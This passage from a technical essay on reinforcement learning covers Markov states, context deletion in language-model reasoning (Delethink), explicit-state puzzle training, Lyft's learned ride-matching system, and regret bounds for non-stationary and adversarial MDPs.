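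Randomising brings no benefit in an MDP with visible states, but here it raises the total from −8 to 0. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) therefore included random policies in the search in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, which develops a framework for learning without estimating the hidden state. Williams and Singh studied such policies in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* because such policies avoid the heavy computation of state estimation. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, policies without memory often do fairly well in practice, although Littman proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

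An agent that can't observe the full state can sometimes make up for it by remembering a few past observations. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart in CartPole, a standard simulation with a maximum score of 500. When the agents could observe positions but not velocities, a policy that used only the current observation scored 43, while one that also received the two previous observations scored 500, because it could infer velocity from successive positions. Developers of language models usually keep the whole transcript, so they don't have to decide how much of it the model needs.

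### An MDP made of text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To train it by reinforcement learning, developers give it a problem, let it write out its reasoning and reward it if the final answer is correct. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, spell out the MDP behind this procedure, which developers usually leave implicit. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens the model generates, the state is

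sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The action aₜ is the next token, yₜ, and the transition appends it to the text:

P(s′ | s, a) = 1 if s′ is s followed by a, and 0 otherwise

The Markov property holds because the state contains the entire past. Stationarity holds because the rule for appending a token never changes. The separate-agent assumption holds as long as the model only writes text. Its weights, the numbers that determine the probability of each next token, are not part of the transcript, and the model cannot change them by writing text during an answer. Training changes the weights between answers, which amounts to trying another policy in the same MDP.

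When the state is the whole history, no state recurs within an answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, and a typical answer is thousands of tokens long. A language model can therefore learn from experience only by generalising from one text to similar ones.

Common training methods do not estimate a value for each state. In the method that Aghajohari and colleagues used, the model writes eight answers to the same problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the correct ones score 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training applies the same score to every token of an answer, including tokens that contributed nothing. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) cites an argument by Samineni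 and colleagues that, with the history as the state, the main methods of this kind are effectively supervised learning conditioned on outcomes.

The growing state also makes long answers require more computation and memory. Most language models use attention, a mechanism that relates each new token to every earlier one. A text of 24,000 tokens contains about 288 million pairs of tokens, and a text four times as long contains about 4.6 billion, sixteen times as many. The model also stores data about every earlier token. For a text of a million tokens, even a small model's stored data fill the memory of an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI.

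### Deleting most of the reasoning

Aghajohari and colleagues kept the model and changed the transition rule. In their method, Delethink, the model first generates up to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning. If it has not finished, the program starts a new context containing only the prompt, the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the first hundred, which may contain a plan. The model can then add another 4,000 tokens before the next reset. Five rounds allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although the context never holds more than about 8,000 of them.

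The tail that passes from one round to the next is the last 4,000 tokens, word for word, rather than a summary. The reward depends only on the final answer, but an answer is more likely to be correct if the tail contains what the next round needs, so training encourages the model to put it there. The program also reprocesses the tail after each reset. Otherwise the stored data for the remaining tokens could still carry information from the deleted ones, as happens in models whose attention is limited to a sliding window.

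The resulting process is almost an MDP over short texts, since the next context depends only on the current one and the next token. But the number of rounds is limited, and a context in the second round can look just like one in the fifth, after which the process stops. With a full transcript, the length would show how much of the budget is left. The best policy may depend on how many rounds remain, as in any problem with a fixed last step. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect a similar effect in one of their results. Models that had never trained with resets sometimes reasoned for longer under small contexts, perhaps because a short context looks like an early stage of the work.

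For the main comparison, the researchers trained two versions of R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One version kept its whole transcript and the other used Delethink. Both trained for 1,000 steps and could reason for up to 24,000 tokens. The researchers tuned the settings for the whole-transcript version and reused them for Delethink, so the tuning did not favour their own method.

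Delethink was more accurate than the ordinary method on three sets of competition problems, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025 and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of 2025. It did as well or slightly better on graduate-level science questions and programming tasks, which were absent from the training data. A third version, with ordinary training and a limit of 8,000 tokens, fell 5.5% short of Delethink. Because a single context of the same size did worse, the later rounds must have helped.

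The difference grew when the models could reason for longer than in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. In a further run of 150 training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model reached 49% on the 2024 AIME, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

Delethink covers a transcript of 24,000 tokens with five overlapping contexts of 8,000, which reduces the number of token pairs in attention from 288 million to about 160 million. At 96,000 tokens, the number falls from 4.6 billion to 736 million. But the rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed, and Delethink processes the tokens it carries between contexts twice. Up to about 30,000 tokens, it therefore needs slightly more total arithmetic than the ordinary method. It was still faster at 24,000 tokens, taking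 215 seconds per training step compared with 248.5, because shorter contexts leave memory free for generating more answers at once.

Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training for reasoning that averages about 96,000 tokens would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. An H100-month is one H100 processor running for a month. They based both figures on the measured time of a single training step. They did not have enough compute to train the ordinary method at this length, so the experiment supports the saving in compute but does not show which method would be more accurate.

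How much text a model needs to keep after a reset depends on the model and the task. R1-Distill models of up to 14 billion parameters, which hadn't been trained with resets, did about equally well whether they kept the last 1,000 or the last 7,000 tokens of an 8,000-token context. Qwen3 30B, a larger model trained on much longer contexts, did better on the mathematics and programming tests when it kept more text. With a context of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within the budget.

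Aghajohari and colleagues also tested deletion on crosswords, where they expected it to fail because the solver needs the words it has already found. On 7 by 7 grids, two larger models trained without resets did about as well with deletion as without it. Deletion made them less accurate on 14 by 14 grids, where the list of words may not fit in the tail.

These results are less surprising for mathematics than they would be for the hidden machine. The prompt of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, so the deleted reasoning contains only work that the model can redo, not evidence about the outside world. An operator who forgets a defective item loses evidence that calculation cannot replace. Aghajohari and colleagues accept a similar limit when they say their method could never work for finding information scattered through a long document.

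### Giving the model the current board

Yuan and Xie replaced the transcript with an explicit state. They began with a combination lock that has ten positions and two actions at each. The correct action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Two small neural networks learned the task by the same method, one with its current position as input and the other with the list of its past actions.

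The first network learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the second had not reached the goal after 800,000. The second network's input contained enough information in principle, since the past actions determine the current position. But there are 1,024 possible records of ten actions and only ten positions, and the network had to learn which records belong to the same position before it could apply what it had learned from one record to another.

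The main experiment used three puzzles. In Sudoku and Futoshiki the player fills a grid with digits according to rules, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to choose one move at a time, with a reward of 1 only if it solved the puzzle. One version received the starting board and a list of the moves it had made, and it solved 2.5% of attempts at Sokoban and 0.2% at Futoshiki. Another received only the current board, and it solved 76.1% at Sokoban and 75.0% at Futoshiki. The gap in Sudoku was small, 92.3% with the move list and 97.1% with the current board, but those puzzles had only six empty cells.

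The comparison is uneven because something other than the model worked out the current board. During training, the puzzle program supplied it. In the tests, a second language model predicted each new board from the last board and the move. This second model had been trained on between 91,000 and 174,000 examples for each puzzle. To see how much of the gain came from this help, Yuan and Xie trained a third version that received every board as well as every move. The full results below differ slightly from the headline figures.

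| What the model received | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All boards and all moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Showing the model the board accounts for about 55 of the 74 points gained in Sokoban, and removing the history accounts for the other 19. In Futoshiki the split is 44 and 31. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model no longer having to reconstruct the board. Removing the history also helped, even though the version with all the boards had all the information that the best version had. Irrelevant history doesn't make an optimal policy worse, but a model that is still learning has to find out that the history is irrelevant.

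Yuan and Xie offer further evidence that the third version had learned to rely on the current board. Without it, the model's score fell almost to zero. With the current board alone, the model kept more than half of its score in Futoshiki and somewhat less than half in Sudoku. But in Sokoban its score fell from 58.2% to 3.1%, which does not fit their explanation well. The shorter input was also unlike anything in the model's training, so the test cannot show exactly what the model used.

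Part of the gap comes from the sparse reward. In another experiment, Yuan and Xie calculated how much each move reduced the chance of a solution and trained the models on that figure after every move. The gap in Futoshiki shrank to 10 points (54.8% compared with 64.8%). Supervised training on solved puzzles reduced it to less than 5 points. A model without the board can therefore learn Futoshiki fairly well, but seldom from a single reward at the end.

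Sokoban is harder to learn without the board, and the scores after supervised training were 2.2% and 56.2%. The form of the moves may explain the difference from Futoshiki. A Futoshiki move names a cell and a digit, so the list of moves describes almost the whole board. A Sokoban move is only a direction, and its effect depends on the walls and boxes around the player at that moment.

Yuan and Xie also turned off the model's written reasoning because, with it on, the model predicted future boards in its own text and solved the puzzle as a whole, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. But people normally use such models with reasoning on, and a model that writes the current board into its transcript has already given itself a state. The score of 2.5% shows how hard it is to play Sokoban from a list of moves without written reasoning, but it is a poor guide to what a reasoning model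 can do with a full transcript.

Their theory shows how using an explicit state can both help and hurt. It assumes deterministic transitions and bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound depends on how often the learner tries the situations that the best policy leads to. If each situation is a whole history, there can be |A|ᴴ of them, where |A| is the number of actions and H the number of steps. With Sokoban's four directions and ten moves, that is over a million for each starting board. Using the current board instead reduces this number, because many histories lead to the same board. But it also adds 2H³ε to the bound, where ε is the chance that the state predictor gets a transition wrong. Since the total reward is at most H, the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1/(2H²), which is 0.5% for ten steps and 0.005% for a hundred. This is a worst-case bound,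 and the shortfall in practice may be much smaller, but one wrongly predicted board can mislead every later decision.

### Tools, files and other people

In the MDP of pure text, the transcript is the whole state, and each transition appends a token by a known rule. When a language model runs programs, edits files or exchanges messages with people, the next piece of text may instead come from a database, a server or a colleague, and depend on conditions the model cannot see. The transcript is then the history of a POMDP, and the model has neither the probabilities nor the time to calculate an exact belief state from it.

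A complete history would still be a Markov state, but transcripts are often incomplete. Suppose an agent reads a shared file, runs a long program and then wants to edit the file. In any hour there is a 20% chance that a colleague changes the file, so the agent's copy is still current with probability 0.8 if the program took one hour and 0.33 if it took five. Unless the transcript records the time, its text is the same in both cases. The Markov property then fails because the state omits the program's running time, which would help predict whether the file has changed.

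The same thing happens between sessions. An agent that changed a server's settings yesterday may start today with an empty transcript, even though yesterday's actions would help it predict what the server will do. Developers can add time stamps to the transcript or let the agent keep notes from one session to the next. Both enlarge the state, but they only cover omissions that someone has foreseen.

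Yuan and Xie suggest that an agent for fixing software could take as its state the current code and the relevant logs from compilers and test runs. This works if the program's behaviour depends on nothing else. But if the program fails whenever a remote database is overloaded, an error message from an hour ago would help to explain the next failure. An agent that had discarded that message and kept only the current code would do worse than one with the full transcript. Removing the history was safe in Sokoban because everyone knew in advance that the board contained all the relevant information.

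### What a summary can lose

Agents that work for a long time eventually run out of room for their transcripts. A common remedy is to replace the older part with a summary. Yuan and Xie point out that the summary is a Markov state only if it is a sufficient statistic for the history, as a belief state is, and that existing methods do not enforce this condition.

An accurate summary can still fail to be a Markov state. Take the hidden machine from the previous section, with its initial 10% chance of being worn, and suppose the operator keeps it for two items, one sound and one defective. If the defective item came second, the machine is now worn with probability 0.55. If it came first, the later sound item is evidence against wear, and the probability is only 0.35. In an endless run of items, the operator should replace the machine when this probability exceeds about 0.37, so the operator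 should replace it in the first case and keep it in the second. The summary "one of the last two items was defective" is true in both cases, so it doesn't tell the operator which action to take.

Whether such a loss matters depends on what the agent must do later. A summary of a debugging session might contain everything needed to fix the current fault but omit a warning about a different part of the program. If the user asks about that part the next day, a history with the warning and one without it are no longer equivalent, though they were for the first task. The agent may recover the warning by running the same tool again, much as a Delethink model can repeat a deleted calculation, but it can't recover the earlier contents of a file that someone has since overwritten, and a person asked the same question again may reply differently. Success with deletion on mathematics problems is therefore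 weak evidence that an agent can safely delete its observations.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The Markov property applies to rewards as well as transitions, and a state that predicts the next state perfectly may still hold too little information to define the task. Suppose an editor wants consistent spelling and will accept either British or American. The text contains "colour" and then "centre", and the state records only which word comes next. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers, one for each spelling of each word.

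No choice of these numbers rewards consistent spelling in the way the editor wants. Let c₁ and c₂ be the rewards for the British and American spellings of the first word, and d₁ and d₂ those for the second, including any discount. The consistent texts earn c₁ + d₁ and c₂ + d₂, and the inconsistent ones earn c₁ + d₂ and c₂ + d₁. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two consistent texts cannot both earn more than the two inconsistent ones. Rewarding only British spelling would change the task.

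If the state also records how the model spelled the first word, the problem disappears, because the second word can earn a reward of 1 for matching it. A full transcript permits any reward that depends on the text, including a single grade for the whole answer, but a shortened context may not. Delethink avoids this problem in its experiments because the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. A reward for consistent notation throughout 24,000 tokens of reasoning would depend on text no longer in the state. Once an agent acts outside the transcript, the reward may also depend on things that were never in it, such as whether a repair still works a week later.

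### Measuring what an observation leaves out

The current observation is not a Markov state if earlier observations improve a prediction that already uses the current observation and action. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, turned this test into a score. The score measures linear correlations between variables two or more steps apart that remain after allowing for other influences, and it gives more weight to longer gaps. In CartPole, hiding the pole's angle or its angular velocity raised the score and sharply reduced the reward. Hiding the cart's position had little effect on either.

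The score also missed some failures. Adding strong independent noise to CartPole's observations ruined the agent's performance but left the score close to zero. Such noise makes earlier observations useful, because several noisy readings give a better estimate of a position than one. The dependence on earlier observations was apparently too weak or too nonlinear for the method to detect.

The 2026 version works in two stages. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A simpler linear method then tries to predict the remaining errors, first from the same information and then with the two previous observations added. The score is the proportion by which the history reduces the error, so it is 0 if the history does not help and 1 if it removes the error completely.

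Mysore tested this score on 16 combinations of a simulated control task and a learning algorithm, using noise correlated over time. As the correlation increased, the score rose in 7 combinations, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. It worked best on a simulated running robot with 17 observed variables. In several simpler tasks, the random forest was flexible enough to learn the pattern of the noise, leaving nothing for the second stage to detect.

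The most strongly correlated noise significantly reduced the reward in 13 of the 16 combinations. However, with the formula that Mysore used, noise with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next has about five times the variance of uncorrelated noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the correlation from that of the higher variance.

The score also depends on which policy collects the data. In the CartPole experiment with hidden velocities, the score was 0.42 for a trained policy and 0.002 for one that acted at random, although both lacked the same information. Mysore suggests that the trained policy stays in a small region of states where velocity matters more. A score near zero therefore does not prove that an observation is Markov, though a high score is a reasonable sign that some memory would help.

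These tests used at most 17 numbers per observation, far less than a transcript contains. In principle, the same comparison would work for an agent's summaries. A developer could predict the next tool output from the summary alone, then from the summary and the deleted text together, and see whether the second prediction is better. However, old text can improve the prediction even when the summary is complete, if the rules have changed. If a tool began to behave differently last week, its past outputs help to show which rules are now in force, so the test would detect a failure of stationarity.

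## A ride-matching service in a city that changes

The assumption of stationarity fits a city poorly, because demand for rides keeps changing. It rises on Friday evenings, jumps when a concert ends and collapsed in the spring of 2020, so a driver waiting at the same corner has different prospects from one hour to the next. Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, nevertheless built an MDP into the system that matches its drivers with riders, and the system keeps learning while in use. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain how the system works and describe the experiment that led Lyft to adopt it everywhere in 2021. Nearly all of them were current or former Lyft employees.

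### What the system estimates

Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting requests and available drivers and looks for the best set of pairs. Sending each rider the nearest free driver can make the total pickup time longer, even with only two riders. For example, driver B is 2 minutes from the first rider and driver A is 3 minutes away. If B goes, a second rider who appears a moment later must wait 10 minutes for A. If A goes, B can reach the second rider in 5 minutes, and the total pickup time falls from 12 minutes to 8.

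Matching in batches helps with this problem but does not account for where each trip leaves the driver. A ride to a quiet suburb may leave the driver with a long wait, while a ride to an airport short of drivers leads straight to another fare. Planning for such effects across the whole city would require a state that records every driver's position. With 1,000 zones, even 50 drivers have 10¹⁵⁰ possible arrangements.

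Lyft therefore models one driver at a time. The state consists of the driver's location, the time and some measures of local supply and demand. The driver either serves a request, for a reward equal to the fare, or stays idle, for a reward of zero. An idle step lasts four seconds and a trip lasts longer, so the model is strictly a semi-MDP, in which steps can differ in length. All drivers share one value function, V(s), which is the discounted amount an average driver in state s can expect to earn from then on. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, the average for that state is $225.

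The score for giving a driver in state s a particular trip is

Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected fare, p the probability of a cancellation, d the length of the trip and s′ the driver's state at its end. To see the effect, ignore cancellations and discounting and take a driver in a zone worth $120. A ride to the suburbs pays $25 and ends in a zone worth $90, so it scores −$5. A ride to the airport pays only $15 but ends in a zone worth $125, so it scores $20. The matching program picks the set of pairs with the highest total score.

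Each match then updates the values:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate α determines how far one trip moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, the airport ride raises the value of the driver's zone from $120 to $122. This method, temporal-difference learning, needs no transition probabilities because it uses actual trips instead of the averages in the Bellman equation. The service uses the new values to choose the next batch of matches, then updates the values again from the results.

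### Turning the algorithm on and off

Companies usually test a change by giving it to half of their users. That would not have worked here, because both halves share the same streets. If the new algorithm moved drivers to where riders needed them, riders in the other half would benefit too, and the comparison would be biased.

Lyft instead ran a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. In a simplified version with one-hour blocks, one algorithm is picked at random for the first hour of each pair, and the other runs in the second. Every assignment is reversed the following week, so that each algorithm runs at, say, 8 a.m. on a Monday. The analysts discarded data from just before and just after each switch.

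The experiment ran for a month across Lyft's regions. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm came on, because it can move drivers only by matching them with riders who are going the right way. Each time block therefore had to last more than four hours, which left fewer than 42 blocks per region each week, instead of the 168 that one-hour blocks would allow.

With the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The estimate comes from Lyft's internal models, which scale up the test results to a full year and so assume that the rest of the year resembles the test period. The gain might be smaller in a market with plenty of drivers, because nearest-driver matching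 works worst when drivers are scarce, as they were after the pandemic.

The control was the old matching algorithm, which did not use learned driver values, so the experiment measures the combined benefit of planning ahead and learning continuously. It cannot show how well a fixed value function, trained once on past trips, would have done.

### Changes the state can record and changes it cannot

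A match that sends a driver from the centre to the airport changes the state for the next decision, because the centre has one driver fewer. The rules stay the same, since a trip still ends at its destination, and a state that listed every driver's location would contain the whole effect of the match. MDPs are designed to describe actions of this kind. When offices close and commuters stay at home, the probabilities of new requests change even if every driver is in the same place as before. Stationarity then fails, unless the state includes whatever caused the fall in demand.

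*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) calls the influence of actions on later states endogeneity, and change that happens independently of the policy exogeneity. The relocation of drivers by the agent's actions is endogeneity under these definitions, but *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) classes it as "action-induced non-stationarity" and describes it as the main challenge in Lyft's case.

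That description fits Lyft's model of a single driver better than it fits the city. The model's state includes other drivers only through measures of local supply. If the system sends twenty drivers to the airport, being there will be worth less to the next driver than estimated, even though the city's rules haven't changed. Part of the non-stationarity in Lyft's model therefore comes from keeping the state small enough to manage. A service could in principle record where its drivers are, but one that changes what people want would have to record their preferences.

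### Putting the time in the state

When rules follow a regular cycle, adding the time to the state makes them stationary again. Divide the day into 96 quarter-hours and let Pₖ be the transition probabilities in quarter-hour k. The enlarged state is the pair (s, k), and its transitions are

P((s′, k + 1) | (s, k), a) = Pₖ(s′ | s, a)

with k returning to 0 after 95. This is a single rule that holds every day. Rush hour no longer changes the rules, because 8 a.m. and 3 a.m. are now different states.

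The drawback is that the same data must cover more states. A city with 1,000 states now has 96,000. If the service observes 960,000 transitions a day, each original state gets 960 of them on average, but each enlarged state gets only 10. Weekends differ from weekdays, so a weekly cycle may be more accurate, but it requires 672,000 states. Each would then average 10 observations a week and take almost two years to reach 960. The city may well have changed by then.

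If the state includes the calendar date and time, one fixed rule can account for any change, because it takes the date as an input and gives the probabilities for that date. But a year of quarter-hours turns 1,000 states into about 35 million, and the number grows for as long as the service runs. A more serious problem is that a dated state never recurs, just as a full history never does. Several Lyft drivers may pass through one zone in the same quarter-hour, but their experience can't by itself be used to predict what happens in any later state. To use it, the system must assume that next Tuesday will resemble last Tuesday, which brings back a form of stationarity.

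Lyft's system computes V(s) as a weighted sum of values attached to zones, time periods, vehicle types and some of their combinations. It can therefore include time without keeping a separate value for every combination of place and time, and a trip in one zone also affects the estimates for neighbouring zones. Over two weeks in one San Francisco neighbourhood, the estimates fell late at night, usually peaked at weekends and differed from one week to the next.

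*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a different choice by DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Its system's values depend on location alone, and they follow the time of day only because the system keeps updating them with new requests. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system, it raised total driver income by more than 1.3%. Researchers at both companies say they were the first to deploy a matching system that learns online, though DiDi's claim is about a major international market.

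A system of this kind has to relearn the morning rush every day. Suppose the true value of a zone jumps from $100 to $150 at 8 a.m., and each trip gives an independent reading of the value with a standard deviation of $20. With α = 0.1, the average estimate takes 22 trips to come within $5 of the new value. With α = 0.5 it takes only four, but once the estimate has settled, its random error has a standard deviation of about $11.50, compared with $4.60 for the slower rate. The best rate therefore depends on how often the city changes.

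Time of day cannot account for irregular events. In Miami, Lyft's estimates for the week of New Year's Eve began close to those of the week before, rose above them when demand increased and drivers became scarce, and were close to them again in the last two days. Azagirre and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithm reacts correctly. The estimates moved in the right direction, but judging whether they moved far enough or soon enough would require a separate measurement of what drivers' time was worth.

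### Limits on change in place of stationarity

A learner needs some connection between past and future, but it does not need rules that never change. Cheung and colleagues replace stationarity with a limit on the total amount of change over T steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, they define

B_r = Σₜ max over s, a of |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

B_p = Σₜ max over s, a of Σₛ′ |pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − pₜ(s′ | s, a)|

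If the chance that a waiting driver gets a request falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, B_p rises by 0.2, because it counts both the fall of 0.1 and the equal rise in the chance of getting no request. A gradual fall over a month adds as much to B_p as a sudden one.

They measure performance by dynamic regret, the total shortfall from an ideal that adjusts to every change. At each step, the ideal earns the best long-run average reward that would be possible if the current rules lasted for ever. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most

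D (B_r + B_p)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

for S states and A actions. D limits the diameter, which is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states. The theorem requires a finite diameter at every step, since an agent that could become permanently stuck might never recover from an early mistake.

With a fixed amount of total change, the average regret per step falls towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many steps. If total change grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, which then doesn't guarantee that the average will fall. A daily cycle makes total change grow this way if the state omits the time of day, because the same changes recur every day. Including the time of day removes the cycle from B_r and B_p, leaving only irregular change for the learner to track. But it also makes S^(2/3) about 21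 times larger and raises D to at least 96, since getting to a different zone at the same time of day takes at least a day, or 96 steps.

Using only recent data to learn under such conditions works well for choices without states, but Cheung and colleagues show that it can fail in an MDP. Suppose two bridges connect the halves of a city and exactly one is open at any time. If a driver happens to try each bridge only while it is closed, neither appears crossable in the recent data, although one was always open. An estimate that mixes data from different times can therefore describe a city that never existed, with a far larger diameter than the real one. They instead consider a wider range of models consistent with the data, including some in which crossing is easy, and plan for the most favourable one.

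Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, obtained better rates with a method that can be added to many existing algorithms. It schedules copies of a learner to run for different lengths of time and always follows the shortest one running at the time. Short copies detect large changes quickly, while longer ones collect enough data to detect smaller changes. The method restarts if performance no longer matches what a stable environment would allow.

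Let L be the number of periods within which the rules stay constant, and let Δ be the total change, measured much as before. The regret of Wei and Luo's method grows as the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T. For Δ = 1 and a million steps, Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T is 11,000, while the rate of Cheung and colleagues gives about 31,600. With ten constant periods, √(LT) is about 3,200. These figures omit constants and the numbers of states and actions, so they can be used to compare growth rates but not to predict losses.

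In tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, Wei and Luo's method needs no advance knowledge of how much the rules will change. In an endless MDP, it must be given either the largest diameter or both L and Δ. Without any of these, it still has a guarantee, but with an additional T^(3/4) term. A ride-hailing company would not know these quantities exactly, and its city has far more states than the theory can handle efficiently. Still, the theorems explain why learning can succeed in a changing city and why a pattern that recurs daily belongs in the state.

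### Arbitrary rewards and arbitrary transitions

Limits on total change are unnecessary if only the rewards vary and the learner is judged by a weaker standard. In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) let an adversary choose a new reward function at every step. They compare the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, rather than with an ideal policy that can change at every step.

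Suppose roads and travel times stay fixed while fares change arbitrarily, and after each step the learner sees the fare for every possible trip, including those nobody made. It can then work out from the same fares what every fixed policy would have earned, because the fares do not affect where such a policy would have sent the drivers.

There are still too many policies to compare one by one, so Even-Dar and colleagues run a small learning procedure in each state that gives more weight to actions that would have done well. The total regret grows only as √T and doesn't depend on the number of states. This result requires that the learner know the transition probabilities and that, under every policy, the effect of the starting state fade at some minimum rate. Lyft's markets took two or three hours to settle after a switch, which gives an idea of that rate in practice.

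*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* gives a similar guarantee if the rewards do not respond to the agent's actions. Lyft's fares may not meet this condition, because the company can raise prices when drivers are scarce, and its matches affect where drivers are scarce.

Arbitrary transitions are much harder. Tian, Wang and colleagues prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) with a version of a combination lock. Each episode has H steps, and each step has two possible states, marked 0 and 1, only one of which is on the path to the reward. The correct action depends on the mark and on a hidden string of H binary digits that never changes, so one fixed policy reaches the reward in every episode. But before each episode, the adversary randomly chooses which mark the correct state will have at each step.

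After an action, the learner sees the mark of its new state, but that state is equally likely to be on or off the path. Only the reward at the end shows whether all the choices were right. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible strings, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal which digit was wrong. If the marks stayed the same, the learner could map the lock's roughly 40 states and plan a route.

Over K episodes, the regret must therefore grow at least as fast as the smaller of √(2ᴴK) and K. For H = 20, the average loss per episode need not fall until the learner has played about a million episodes. This bound holds even for learners that use their whole history and have unlimited computing power. But when the transitions are fixed and the rewards are arbitrary, Tian and colleagues cite a rate of √K, even if the learner does not know the transitions and sees only its own rewards.

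| What may change | What the learner sees | Compared with | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, arbitrarily | Every reward; transitions known | Best fixed policy | At most √T |
| Rewards, arbitrarily | Its own rewards and transitions | Best fixed policy | At most √K |
| Both, with total change Δ | Its own rewards and transitions; largest diameter known | Best policy for each step's rules | At most the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T |
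| Transitions, arbitrarily | Its own rewards and transitions | Best fixed policy | At least the smaller of √(2ᴴK) and K |

If the learner could inspect the whole lock after each episode, it could check every string against it and would no longer lack information, but computation would still be a problem. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, an earlier conference paper by Even-Dar and colleagues, showed that the problem becomes computationally hard when the dynamics change. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for this case but leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve low regret, since a learner only has to choose its next action, not write out a complete policy.

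These are worst cases, and a city's changes aren't designed to defeat Lyft. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) gives a regret bound of √T + C, where C measures how adversarial the transitions are, so a small amount of interference adds little to the regret. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) finds that regret grows more slowly with episode length when the adversary controls only a small, fixed set of steps.

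### A fixed world that seems to change

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024 that an agent can have the same trouble even in a world whose rules are fixed. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) summarises their big world hypothesis as the claim that the real world is much more complex than any agent in it can represent, and therefore appears to change unpredictably.

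For example, suppose a festival beside one zone runs for five nights, stops for five and starts again. A driver's time in that zone is worth $60 on festival nights and $20 on the others, but the agent's state does not include the festival's schedule. If the agent settles on the average of $40, it is wrong by $20 every night. If it always uses the previous night's value, it is wrong by $40 on one night in five and right on the rest, an average error of $8. The agent that never settles does better, even though the pattern of values never changes. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sutton and others that found the same advantage when observations were not Markov.

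Adding the programme to the state would solve the problem in this example. But the hypothesis implies that the state would always need further additions, because a small agent always leaves something out. This is true whether or not the agent is part of the world it must represent, though the argument is stronger if it is.

Some researchers conclude from this that the MDP is the wrong starting point. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise three habits of the field. Researchers model environments in detail but have no standard model of an agent. They treat learning as a search for a solution, after which it can stop. They also assume that maximising a reward can express every goal, although this rules out, for instance, goals whose values cannot be compared. Abel and colleagues would abandon the first two habits and treat the third with more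 care. They suggest that learning can be continual adaptation instead of a search that ends.

Bowling and Elelimy go further and replace the Markov decision process with a history process, a function that takes everything that has happened so far and the next action, and gives the probabilities of the next observation. It does not assume that there is a Markov state smaller than the history, that there are resets, or that an earlier situation can ever recur. They point out that someone who has read their sentence can never return to the state of not having read it.

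Any history process is also an MDP whose state is the whole history, so this changes less than it seems to. But those states never repeat, so results that rely on revisiting states no longer apply. The practical disagreement is about what to require of a learner in this setting, where there may be no optimal policy for it to find.

### Judging a learner where it finds itself

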